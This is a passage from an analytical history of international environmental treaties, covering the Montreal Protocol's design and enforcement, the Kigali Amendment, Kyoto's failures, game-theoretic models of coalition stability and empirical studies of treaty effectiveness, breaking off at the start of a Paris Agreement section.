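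The original text, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), contains concessions to some of these large users. Members of the European Community could meet their consumption limits jointly. Another clause let a country add output from factories under construction to its 1986 figure if its national legislation had already provided for those factories. This suited the Soviet Union, which was in the middle of a five-year plan.

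Each party had to cap its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, at 80 per cent of that level from July 1993, and at 50 per cent from July 1998. It also had to freeze its consumption of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. Similar limits applied to production, though producers could make somewhat more to supply developing countries.

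Basing cuts on past output gives countries a reason to produce more before negotiations finish. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) tested for this with a model of two players, the United States and the rest of the world. It found that the two behaved differently and that anticipation of the treaty increased world production overall.

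### The ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 required parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Within three years they also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Parties that did not object to the list then had to ban imports of those products from non-parties. The parties had five years to decide whether they could do the same for goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they concluded that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell how a finished circuit board had been cleaned.

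The original export rules were looser. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Other parties could, but they could no longer subtract those exports from their calculated consumption, so each tonne sold to a non-party left one tonne less for use at home. The parties later banned all exports to non-parties, as shown in the current text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*.

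According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the trade ban was meant to stop companies from moving CFC factories to countries outside the treaty. It therefore addressed leakage as well as giving outsiders a reason to join. A non-party could still trade if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the controls and had submitted the data to prove it.

### Developing countries and the Multilateral Fund

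Article 5 let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person delay each step by ten years, provided they stayed below that amount. Because the limit was per person, it was generous to populous countries. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have raised its consumption to some 330,000 tonnes a year, more than the United States used in 1986.

Even so, China and India stayed out. They used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of households, and they did not want to buy substitutes at prices set by the Western companies that held the patents. In the 1987 text, members promised only to "facilitate" access to alternative technology and financial help. If the two countries had built a large CFC industry, they could have offset much of the members' cuts.

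In London in June 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund. Developed countries pay into it, and it covers the agreed incremental costs of compliance, meaning the extra cost of switching to substitutes. A committee of seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries decides how to spend the money, and neither group can outvote the other. The budget for the first three years was $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. India also obtained a clause acknowledging that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

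By 2010, the parties had phased out the most damaging ozone-depleting chemicals, including CFCs and halons, in developing countries that could not have paid for the change alone. These countries were still using hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that had replaced some CFCs and had a later deadline. The International Science Council therefore overstates the result when it says that all 142 developing countries had completely phased out CFCs, halons and other ozone-depleting substances by 2010.

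The Fund still depends on what donors will give. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. Their own experts had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. The Ozone Secretariat nevertheless calls the package adequate.

### Tightening the rules

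The 1987 limits would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades and halving emissions would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine. But the protocol gave the parties an unusual way to tighten the limits without new ratifications. If they could not reach consensus, two thirds of those voting could adjust the controls, provided they represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it, six months after formal notice. In London the parties changed the voting rule to require majorities among both developing and developed countries.

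The original text also made it hard for reluctant states to weaken the planned cuts. The final reduction, to 50 per cent, would go ahead unless two thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

The parties went further and faster than the protocol first required. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC consumption in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They have so far adopted adjustments by consensus, but the protocol allows a vote, and a state that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

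An adjustment can change the timetable only for chemicals already in the treaty. Adding new ones requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, as the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains. Many members could have kept only their original obligations, but under Article 4, a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. The ban on trade with non-parties therefore gives existing members a reason to accept new controls.

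Expert panels supplied the technical case for each change. The treaty requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990, and to convene panels beforehand on the science, environmental effects and available technology. Many of the technology experts worked for companies that used the chemicals, so they knew which replacements would work. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives these panels much of the credit for the repeated tightening. When a panel identified a feasible reduction, governments found it hard to argue that it was impossible. Companies also learned about solutions from one another through the panels.

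### When members fall behind

In 1987 the negotiators could not agree on what to do about a party that broke the rules, and Article 8 required the parties to work out a procedure later. They adopted a permanent one in 1992. Other parties, the Secretariat or the party itself can bring a case to a committee of ten parties. The committee looks for a settlement and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which can offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend privileges under the treaty.

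Russia was the first serious case of noncompliance. In 1995 it told the other parties that it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline. They recommended international funding for its phase-out but, over its objections, restricted its exports of the chemicals. Donors then paid to close its factories, and Russia ended production in 2000. The combination of funding and export restrictions worked because Russia wanted the money and had admitted the problem. A government that concealed its violations would have been harder to deal with.

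### Did one country's ratification lead to another's?

Ulrich Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, examined whether governments joined the protocol sooner because others had. In his model, each government decides in each period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. If one country's ratification makes membership more attractive to others, ratifications are strategic complements and speed one another up. If it makes free riding more attractive, they are strategic substitutes, and each country has a reason to wait.

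Wagner used the ratification dates of 140 countries, recorded to the day. He linked the countries by trade, shared membership of international organisations and CFC emissions, and looked for the parameter values at which simulated ratification dates best matched the real ones. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on environmental treaties, reports that he found ratifications of the Montreal Protocol to be strong complements, meaning that each country's ratification encouraged others to ratify. The effect shortened the average time to ratification by 12 per cent, or 208 days. Economic dependence and trade seemed to matter most, but links to other diplomatic issues, reputation and a sense of fairness also contributed.

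These figures imply that the average country would have taken nearly five years to ratify without influence from others, so a gain of seven months is useful but modest. Because every country eventually ratified, the study can show what sped up ratification but not what makes a country stay out permanently.

Other studies in the survey help to interpret the trade result. Eric Neumayer examined six treaties and found that a country's imports and exports were related to participation only in the three that restrict trade, one of which was the Montreal Protocol. This suggests that the link doesn't exist simply because trading countries are more cooperative, since it would then have appeared in the other three as well. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, also found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster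 ratification of the Protocol's amendments.

### Why it worked

Scholars disagree about how much of this success came from the treaty's design. Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), stresses the trade ban, which made staying out costly, and the payments that made joining fair to poor countries. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), emphasises that the United States had much to gain from acting and very little to lose. Others point out that CFCs had cheap substitutes and few producers, which a treaty cannot bring about through its design.

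Sunstein's main evidence is a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which put the cost of the Protocol to the United States at $21 billion and the benefits at almost $3.6 trillion, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided by 2165. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefits would still have been nearly $1.4 trillion. A forecast over almost two centuries is bound to be rough, but the benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the cost, so even a very large error would leave the United States with little reason to free-ride.

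That explains American leadership better than it explains why so many other countries followed. Ozone loss is slight in the tropics, and people with darker skin have a much lower risk of skin cancer. India had less to gain than the United States from any cut, and much less money to pay for it.

Economists have also asked whether the treaty only recorded what countries would have done without it. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that it did, at least at first, because richer countries had already cut their CFC emissions roughly in proportion to their income. Wagner (2009), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good?*, found that Murdoch and Sandler's emissions data were largely imputed and overstated the reductions. When he repeated the analysis with figures countries had reported to the United Nations, the pattern disappeared. This removes one argument that countries would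 have made the cuts anyway, but it does not show how large an effect the treaty had.

Cheap substitutes made the later phase-out of CFCs affordable, but they were partly a result of the treaty. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when it no longer expected regulation to create a market for them. In 1986 it said it could develop them within about five years if regulation gave it a reason to. Dugoua (2021), in the first quantitative study of the treaty's effect on research into substitutes, finds that patents and scientific articles on them increased after 1987. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

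The chemical companies' interests are also hard to separate from the treaty's design. Rabe (2026) writes that major American firms were already securing patents on the next generation of chemicals, and saw an advantage in the Protocol's combination of trade restrictions and subsidies. The trade ban closed markets to producers that stayed with CFCs, and the Fund helped poor countries buy the replacements. Without these provisions, the treaty would have benefited the companies less, and they might not have supported it.

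The best evidence that the trade ban worked comes from places that could expect little or no money from the Fund. Taiwan could not join the treaty or claim money from the Fund because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state, yet it followed the timetable for developed countries. South Korea had been planning to expand its CFC production, but joined in February 1992. Duncan Brack, in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), attributes both decisions largely to the fear of losing export markets. The timing suggests that China and India joined because of the Fund, since both had refused to join before it existed and did so within two years of its creation. But the trade ban was also about to cover more products, so they had two reasons to join.

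### CFC-11 from eastern China

Parties report their own production, imports and exports to the Secretariat each year, and the treaty provides no inspectors to check the figures. All parties were due to stop producing CFC-11, once a common ingredient in insulating foam, by 2010. Its concentration in the atmosphere should then have fallen a little faster each year.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes, or about a quarter. Old refrigerators and buildings still leaked CFC-11, but not enough to explain the increase, so somebody was probably making it again. Their measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia. Two months later the Environmental Investigation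 Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global increase to eastern China by combining readings from stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island with models of how the wind carries gases. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because few other industrial regions had monitoring stations close enough.

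China inspected foam manufacturers, closed illegal production sites and promised better monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had dropped to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. The other parties had pressed China for explanations but never formally found it in breach.

The violation ended soon after scientists discovered it, but the discovery took them more than five years, and the treaty's own reporting system did not detect it. Scientists were able to detect it because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and has no natural source. They could locate it only because two stations happened to be downwind.

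The parties have not yet filled the gaps in monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at their meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, they discussed new stations, especially in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed a similar discrepancy for HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas whose observed levels do not match the emissions countries report. They asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

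### The Kigali Amendment

Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These do not damage the ozone layer, but some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. That October, after seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali to bring HFCs under the Protocol.

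The amendment needed only twenty ratifications and entered into force on 1 January 2019. It requires countries to cut HFCs from a baseline on one of several timetables, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Developed countries began in 2019 and must cut by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, began in 2024 and must cut by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group that includes India and the Gulf states starts in 2028 and must cut by 85 per cent by 2047. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Full compliance could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

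Kigali also bears on the dispute about why the original treaty worked. A country that cuts HFCs gains only its share of a more stable climate, without the large national benefits, such as less skin cancer, that Sunstein stresses. The parties still agreed to binding cuts, within a treaty that already had a fund, expert panels and thirty years of experience. But the other favourable conditions remained, since substitutes existed for many uses and American companies again held patents on some of them. The US Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with strong support from industry.

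Membership had reached 169 by 7 November 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). The head of the Secretariat had urged all parties to ratify by the tenth anniversary in October 2026. Some missed that date, and on 18 November 2026 allAfrica reported a total of 176 out of 198. The 22 that have not ratified include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Algeria. They face little immediate pressure to join because the ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not begin until 2033.

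## Kyoto and the theory of why treaties stay small, 1992 to 2022

Governments followed the same steps on climate change as they had on the ozone layer, adopting a general convention first and then a protocol with binding limits. They adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol did not restrict trade with non-parties. It also never required developing countries to limit their emissions. It eventually had 192 parties, but fewer than forty ever had to meet a target, and the number with targets fell as the targets became stricter.

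### Targets for rich countries only

Under the 1992 convention, industrialised countries aimed to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, but were not legally required to. By 1995 most were likely to miss that aim, and governments meeting in Berlin agreed to negotiate binding limits. They exempted developing countries from new commitments, on the grounds that rich countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to act.

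Because of the exemption, the treaty lost its largest prospective member, the United States. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also scheduling limits for developing countries in the same period. The negotiators in Kyoto kept the exemption and agreed that industrialised countries would cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels on average between 2008 and 2012. The European Union promised a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 per cent and Japan 6 per cent, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level and Iceland could emit 10 per cent more than it had in 1990. Countries could buy unused allowances from one another, or earn credits by paying for projects that reduced emissions in developing countries.

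President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have lost. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, objecting that it exempted China and India and would harm the American economy.

### Fifty-five countries and 55 per cent

The protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Iceland became the 55th country to ratify in May 2002, but the emissions condition was much harder to meet. The United States had produced 36.1 per cent of the group's emissions and Russia 17.4 per cent. The rest of the group accounted for only 46.5 per cent, so the American refusal to ratify gave Russia a veto. Australia, with 2.1 per cent, also refused until 2007, which made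 Japan's 8.5 per cent indispensable as well.

The countries whose ratification now mattered most asked for concessions. At talks in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001, Japan, Canada and Russia obtained generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests. Russia's allowance for managed forests rose from about 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. Its target was already easy to meet, because its industry had collapsed after 1990, leaving its emissions more than a third below the permitted level. Russia could sell the difference, which critics called "hot air", although the American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer. Russia also wanted to join the World Trade Organization. The European Union agreed terms for Russian membership in May 2004, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would move faster towards ratifying Kyoto. Russia ratified in November, and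 the protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

The Montreal Protocol had met an even higher threshold in little more than a year. A threshold based on weight does little harm when the states with the most weight want the agreement, but if one of them refuses, the others can demand concessions in return for ratifying.

### Weak penalties and Canada's exit

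A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit was supposed to make up the excess plus a further 30 per cent in the next period, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. But the next period's targets were still to be negotiated, so a country that owed reductions could ask for a loose target, refuse one or leave the treaty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, called the limits too generous but argued that tightening them would achieve nothing unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance. Trade restrictions might do this, though he doubted that governments would regard severe ones as legitimate or believe that anyone would impose them. He preferred to break the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Governments did something similar in the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons.

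Canada had promised a 6 per cent cut, but by 2010 its emissions were about 17 per cent above their 1990 level. In December 2011 its government announced that it would withdraw, saying it would otherwise have to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars on credits from abroad. The protocol allowed any party to leave on a year's notice. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended, and Canada paid no penalty.

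Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in the protocol's first period met their targets, nine of them by buying allowances or credits. Much of the reduction came from the economic collapse of the former Soviet bloc, which happened before countries negotiated the protocol. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels meanwhile rose by more than 40 per cent between 1990 and 2010, mostly in countries without a target.

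In Doha in December 2012, the remaining participants agreed to a second period, from 2013 to 2020, with an average cut of 18 per cent below 1990 levels. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but refused new targets. The European Union, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and a few others accepted them, but together they produced only about 15 per cent of world emissions. The Doha amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of all the parties, and it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

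### Why three countries hold together and a fourth stays out

Economists had predicted something like this before Kyoto. They reasoned that a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would respond. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco analysed such treaties in 1993, as did Barrett (1994) in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*.

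In a simplified example, a hundred equal countries each choose whether to abate, meaning to cut their emissions by a fixed amount. Abating costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that abates alone loses 1.5, so without an agreement no country abates. If all hundred abated, each would receive 100, pay 2.5 and be 97.5 better off.

Suppose that some of them form a coalition, whose members abate whenever this makes them better off as a group. Two members would each receive 2 and pay 2.5, so they do nothing. Three members each receive 3 and pay 2.5, a net gain of 0.5. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop abating because they would lose by continuing, and the one that left gets nothing, so each member prefers to stay. A fourth country would receive 4 and pay 2.5 as a member, a net gain of 1.5, but it stays out because it gets 3 for free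 as an outsider.

| Members | Net gain of each member | What a member would get by leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | Nobody abates |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0, since the other two would stop | The coalition holds |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | One member leaves |
| 50 | 47.5 | 49 | Members leave until three remain |
| 100 | 97.5 | 99 | Members leave until three remain |

In any coalition larger than three, a member that leaves saves 2.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own abatement, because the remaining members still gain by abating. Leaving therefore always brings a net gain of 1.5. The coalition of three produces a total gain of 292.5 for the hundred countries, 3 per cent of the 9,750 available if all abated. Each of the 97 outsiders gains six times as much as a member.

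The stable size in this example is the cost of abating divided by the benefit to one country, rounded up to a whole number. Large coalitions are therefore possible, but only when they achieve little. If abating cost 99.5 instead of 2.5, all hundred countries would have to take part to make it worthwhile, and none could leave without ending the agreement, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett used two different models and similarly concluded that when many countries share a resource, agreements can improve little on what would happen without them.

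All hundred countries could threaten to stop abating if anyone leaves, but they would have a strong reason not to follow through. A country that believed the threat would stay, since it would lose 97.5 by leaving. But after one departure, the other 99 would still gain 96.5 each by continuing to abate. Barrett's second model addresses this problem. In it, countries interact repeatedly and can punish a defector, but only with punishments that the others would not prefer to call off. This excludes most severe punishments, because countries that punish a polluter by polluting also harm themselves.

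Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments could enlarge a coalition, but only if some members first committed themselves to stay. In the example, a fourth member's abatement is worth 1 to each of the three founders, or 3 altogether. The newcomer needs only 1.5 to make joining as good as staying out, so the founders can pay this and still be better off. But once four countries are abating, any founder could leave, stop paying and still get 3 from the other three countries' abatement. If the founders could not leave, they could afford to bring in all 97 outsiders. Each founder would pay 48.5 and still come out 49 ahead.

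### What the model leaves out

The result assumes that all countries are equal and decide at the same time with full information, and that each unit of abatement is worth the same no matter how many other countries abate. It also assumes that joining brings no benefit apart from abatement, that a country that leaves loses no trade, aid or reputation, and that each government cares only about its own country's net gain.

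Several of these fail in practice, and they do not all change the answer in the same direction. A country large enough to gain more than 2.5 from its own abatement would abate without any treaty, much as the United States had reason to cut CFCs alone. A penalty of more than 1.5 on each outsider would make joining the better choice, and economists later based their proposals for climate clubs on that idea. The European Union kept its Kyoto target and accepted a stricter one, although it could have left as easily as Canada. Voters who want their government to act, or who dislike breaking a promise, can keep a country in a treaty that brings it no economic gain.

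The model nevertheless fits Kyoto better than the count of 192 parties suggests. The treaty required almost nothing of most parties. Among those with targets, the countries that would have had to make large and costly cuts were the most likely to stay out or leave.

### Starting with the states that want most

In Barrett's model, all countries want the same thing, so it makes no difference which ones start. In reality, some states want much stricter rules than others, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) built a strategy on this difference in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They observe that many international organisations start small and grow, and argue that this is because founders can get deeper cooperation by admitting only the keenest states at first and the rest later, as their preferences move closer to the founders'.

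An example with eleven equal states shows how this works. The keenest state wants a 55 per cent cut in emissions, the next wants 50 per cent, and so on down to the eleventh, which wants 5 per cent. All members must make the same cut, they raise it five percentage points at a time, and any change needs two thirds of the votes.

If all eleven states begin together, a change needs eight votes. Eight states want a cut of at least 20 per cent but only seven want 25, so they agree on 20. If the five keenest begin alone, they need only four votes and reach 40 per cent. If the other six join later, seven of the eleven members would prefer a smaller cut, but they need eight votes to get it. The same states under the same voting rule end up with a cut twice as large, because the founders could adopt it without the latecomers' votes.

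The voting rule is essential because, if a simple majority could change the policy, the eleven members would lower the cut to 30 per cent. The founders also have to control admission, since a state that joins early for an unrelated reason, such as a military alliance, also gets a vote. The European Community protected its founders' rules more strongly by requiring applicants to accept existing law.

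Yet the founders still need other states to join. A state that wants a 5 per cent cut has no reason to join a group that requires 40 unless its preferences change or membership brings it something else. Preferences can change when a technology becomes cheaper or a new government takes office. Without new members, five equal states cutting by 40 per cent achieve slightly less than eleven cutting by 20, though a sixth member would put the smaller group ahead. Under Kyoto, the European Union and others went ahead in the hope that more states would follow. Canada became less willing to cut emissions after a change of government in 2006. China did not accept a limit, and its emissions more than doubled in the decade after the protocol was adopted.

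Research on trade agreements offers some support for the idea that order matters. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups tend to reach shallower agreements when they first negotiate, because their members want different things. They expect no such trade-off when an established group later makes agreements with others.

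### If each state can have its own target

Downs and his co-authors assumed that every member must adopt the same policy. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that their conclusion depends on this assumption. When members can accept different obligations, a reluctant state can join on easy terms without anyone else having to do less. Kyoto was such a treaty, with targets ranging from an 8 per cent cut to a 10 per cent increase.

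Gilligan's article presents a mathematical model of bargaining, not a statistical test. In the model, one state proposes a treaty that names the members and sets a pollution level for each. If any invited state refuses, the negotiators start again, possibly with a new proposer. The proposer has to give each state enough to make it sign and then to keep it from cheating, but has no reason to give more.

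In one numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to 2.18, with the fifth state cutting its pollution by the smallest proportion, from 2 units to 1.34. If the other four exclude it, the fifth state makes no cut and the four together emit 1.47 units instead of 0.84, for a total of 3.47. The fifth state's cuts make the treaty more valuable to everyone, so the proposer can ask the others for more in return.

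The fifth state would rather stay outside the treaty. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that no treaty can take effect until every invited state agrees, and acknowledges that this is a limitation. In practice, the other four might go ahead without the fifth, which would then free ride as in Barrett's model. Gilligan's result therefore weakens one reason for starting small, the fear that reluctant members will dilute the rules, but does not reduce the free-rider problem.

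He also points out that some successful organisations began with broad membership. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty that led to the World Trade Organization, had 23 founding members, about 60 per cent of the market economies of the time. Its early members included some of the most protectionist countries in the world, such as India.

### Do demanding treaties lose members?

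Governments often weaken a treaty to get more signatures. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave the example of an environmental plan for the Mediterranean. Its members reached consensus by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. A single case cannot show how common this is.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether deeper treaties, those with specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement, attract fewer countries. They compared the text of more than 200 global environmental treaties concluded since 1950 with the number of ratifications each received. They chose global treaties so that each would have the same pool of possible members.

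They found no significant effect of monitoring or enforcement provisions. The evidence on specific obligations, such as numerical limits, is less settled. The working paper version found a small, statistically insignificant negative effect, while the published article reports that specific obligations reduce participation. Assistance had a clearer effect. Treaties that promised poorer members financial or technical help had substantially more ratifications. The Montreal Protocol's fund seems to have encouraged China and India to ratify.

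Such a comparison can easily understate the trade-off, because governments write treaties with ratification in mind. A clause that would have deterred half the members probably never reaches the final text, so treaties with strict clauses tend to be those whose likely members could accept them. Ratifications also count equally whether or not they bring obligations. Developing countries that ratified Kyoto count as members of a treaty with specific limits, although none of those limits applied to them.

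A treaty's wording may also be a poor guide to its depth in practice. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, distinguishes what members have agreed to do from how far they cooperate, which it estimates from the additional trade between them.

### Which treaties achieve their aims

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties work, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies. Of these, 82 had enough detail to combine in a statistical analysis of 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with Poirier.

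Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Some were associated with harm. Countries had more child labour after ratifying the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit while facing few consequences if they break them.

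Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. Enforcement here means a specific sanction, such as a fine or expulsion, that a court or committee could impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because a country that breaks them can lose access to others' markets even if the treaty provides no penalty.

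The conclusion about enforcement agrees with Barrett's, but it does not show that adding a penalty to a weak treaty would make it work. Governments accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, so their willingness to comply may explain both the penalty and the result. The studies also measured very different outcomes, from tariffs to child deaths, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic to compare them. A Z-statistic depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the effect, which makes it a better guide to whether a study detected an effect than to how much a treaty changed. The studies covered only 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, chosen because somebody had collected data on them.

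Treaties tended to have larger effects when few countries had negotiated them, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. He and Hoffman think seeking consensus among many governments may gradually weaken the text. Measured effects were also larger soon after signing than after ratification or entry into force, which may mean that the negotiations themselves change behaviour.

The finding about size favours small negotiations, but it does not show what happens as a coalition widens. To learn that, researchers would have to compare, over time, treaties that started small and grew with similar treaties that started large. They would also need to include attempts that never became treaties. Neither Hoffman's data nor Bernauer's would include a group of three governments that gave up after failing to attract a fourth.

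### Alive, dead or neither

An agreement can also last for decades without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international organisations whose members had agreed to promote trade among themselves. She classified each one for every year it existed between 1948 and 2013. An organisation was alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much with one another as their size, distance and other ties would predict. It was a zombie if it still operated but its members traded less than that. It was dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations recorded it as inactive or no longer listed it.

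Organisations were alive in about 52 per cent of the observations, zombies in 38 per cent and dead in 10 per cent. Each observation covers one organisation in one year, so these figures do not mean that 10 per cent of the 70 had died by 2013. An organisation could also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, held no summit after 1994 because of disputes among its members, but Gray counts it as alive again in 2013.

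Gray attributes much of the difference to staff. Organisations did better if their officials had real authority and if the headquarters was in a city where capable people wanted to work. She measured each city's appeal by the hardship allowance the US State Department paid its employees there. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, where rising crime and poverty made it hard to recruit senior staff. In one version of her analysis, more ambitious organisations were more likely to die.

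The trade measure is rough. Countries may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to their organisation, and an organisation that fails at trade may succeed at something else. Gray notes that the Economic Community of West African States did little to free trade but became one of Africa's most effective peacekeepers. Her figures also cover only organisations with a secretariat, and a treaty without one costs almost nothing to keep in force.

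In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), Gray argues that a stagnant institution has not always failed, because regular meetings preserve legal authority and working relationships that members can use when politics change. The parties to the Kyoto Protocol still hold a formal session at the annual United Nations climate conference, though no country has had a target under it since the end of 2020.

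## The Paris Agreement and the pledge model, 2009 to 2026

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for a minority of countries, and these were never extended to the rest. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 took the opposite approach, which some writers have since proposed for AI. Nearly every country joined at the start, each chose its own target, and all are expected to set stricter targets every five years. By late 2026 the United States had left twice and most other members had filed new targets. If they meet those targets, the world will still warm by about 2.6°C by 2100, compared with the agreement's goal of well below 2°C.

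### From Copenhagen to Paris

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to decide what would follow Kyoto's first commitment period, but could not agree on binding targets. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short text, the Copenhagen Accord, that invited each country to set its own target. Bolivia, Sudan, Venezuela and a few others objected, partly because a handful of leaders had drafted it in private. The conference therefore only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it, but most large emitters submitted pledges anyway. The United States and China now both had targets under the same arrangement, which had never happened under Kyoto.

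In Durban in 2011, governments agreed to negotiate a new agreement that would apply to all countries, and in Warsaw in 2013 they asked each country to prepare its own contribution in advance. A co-chair of the talks, writing for the London research institute IIED (2021), recalls that the two chairs proposed the Warsaw decision themselves instead of waiting for governments to supply a text. The United States and China announced their targets together in November 2014. More than 180 countries had submitted contributions by the time the Paris conference opened, so negotiators could bargain over rules and money instead of national targets.

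To take effect, the agreement needed ratification by 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of global emissions. Kyoto had used the same two numbers but counted only industrialised countries' emissions. China produced about 20 per cent of the global total and the United States about 18, so the agreement could have entered into force even if neither had ratified it. They ratified together in September 2016, and it took effect on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption.

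### How the agreement works

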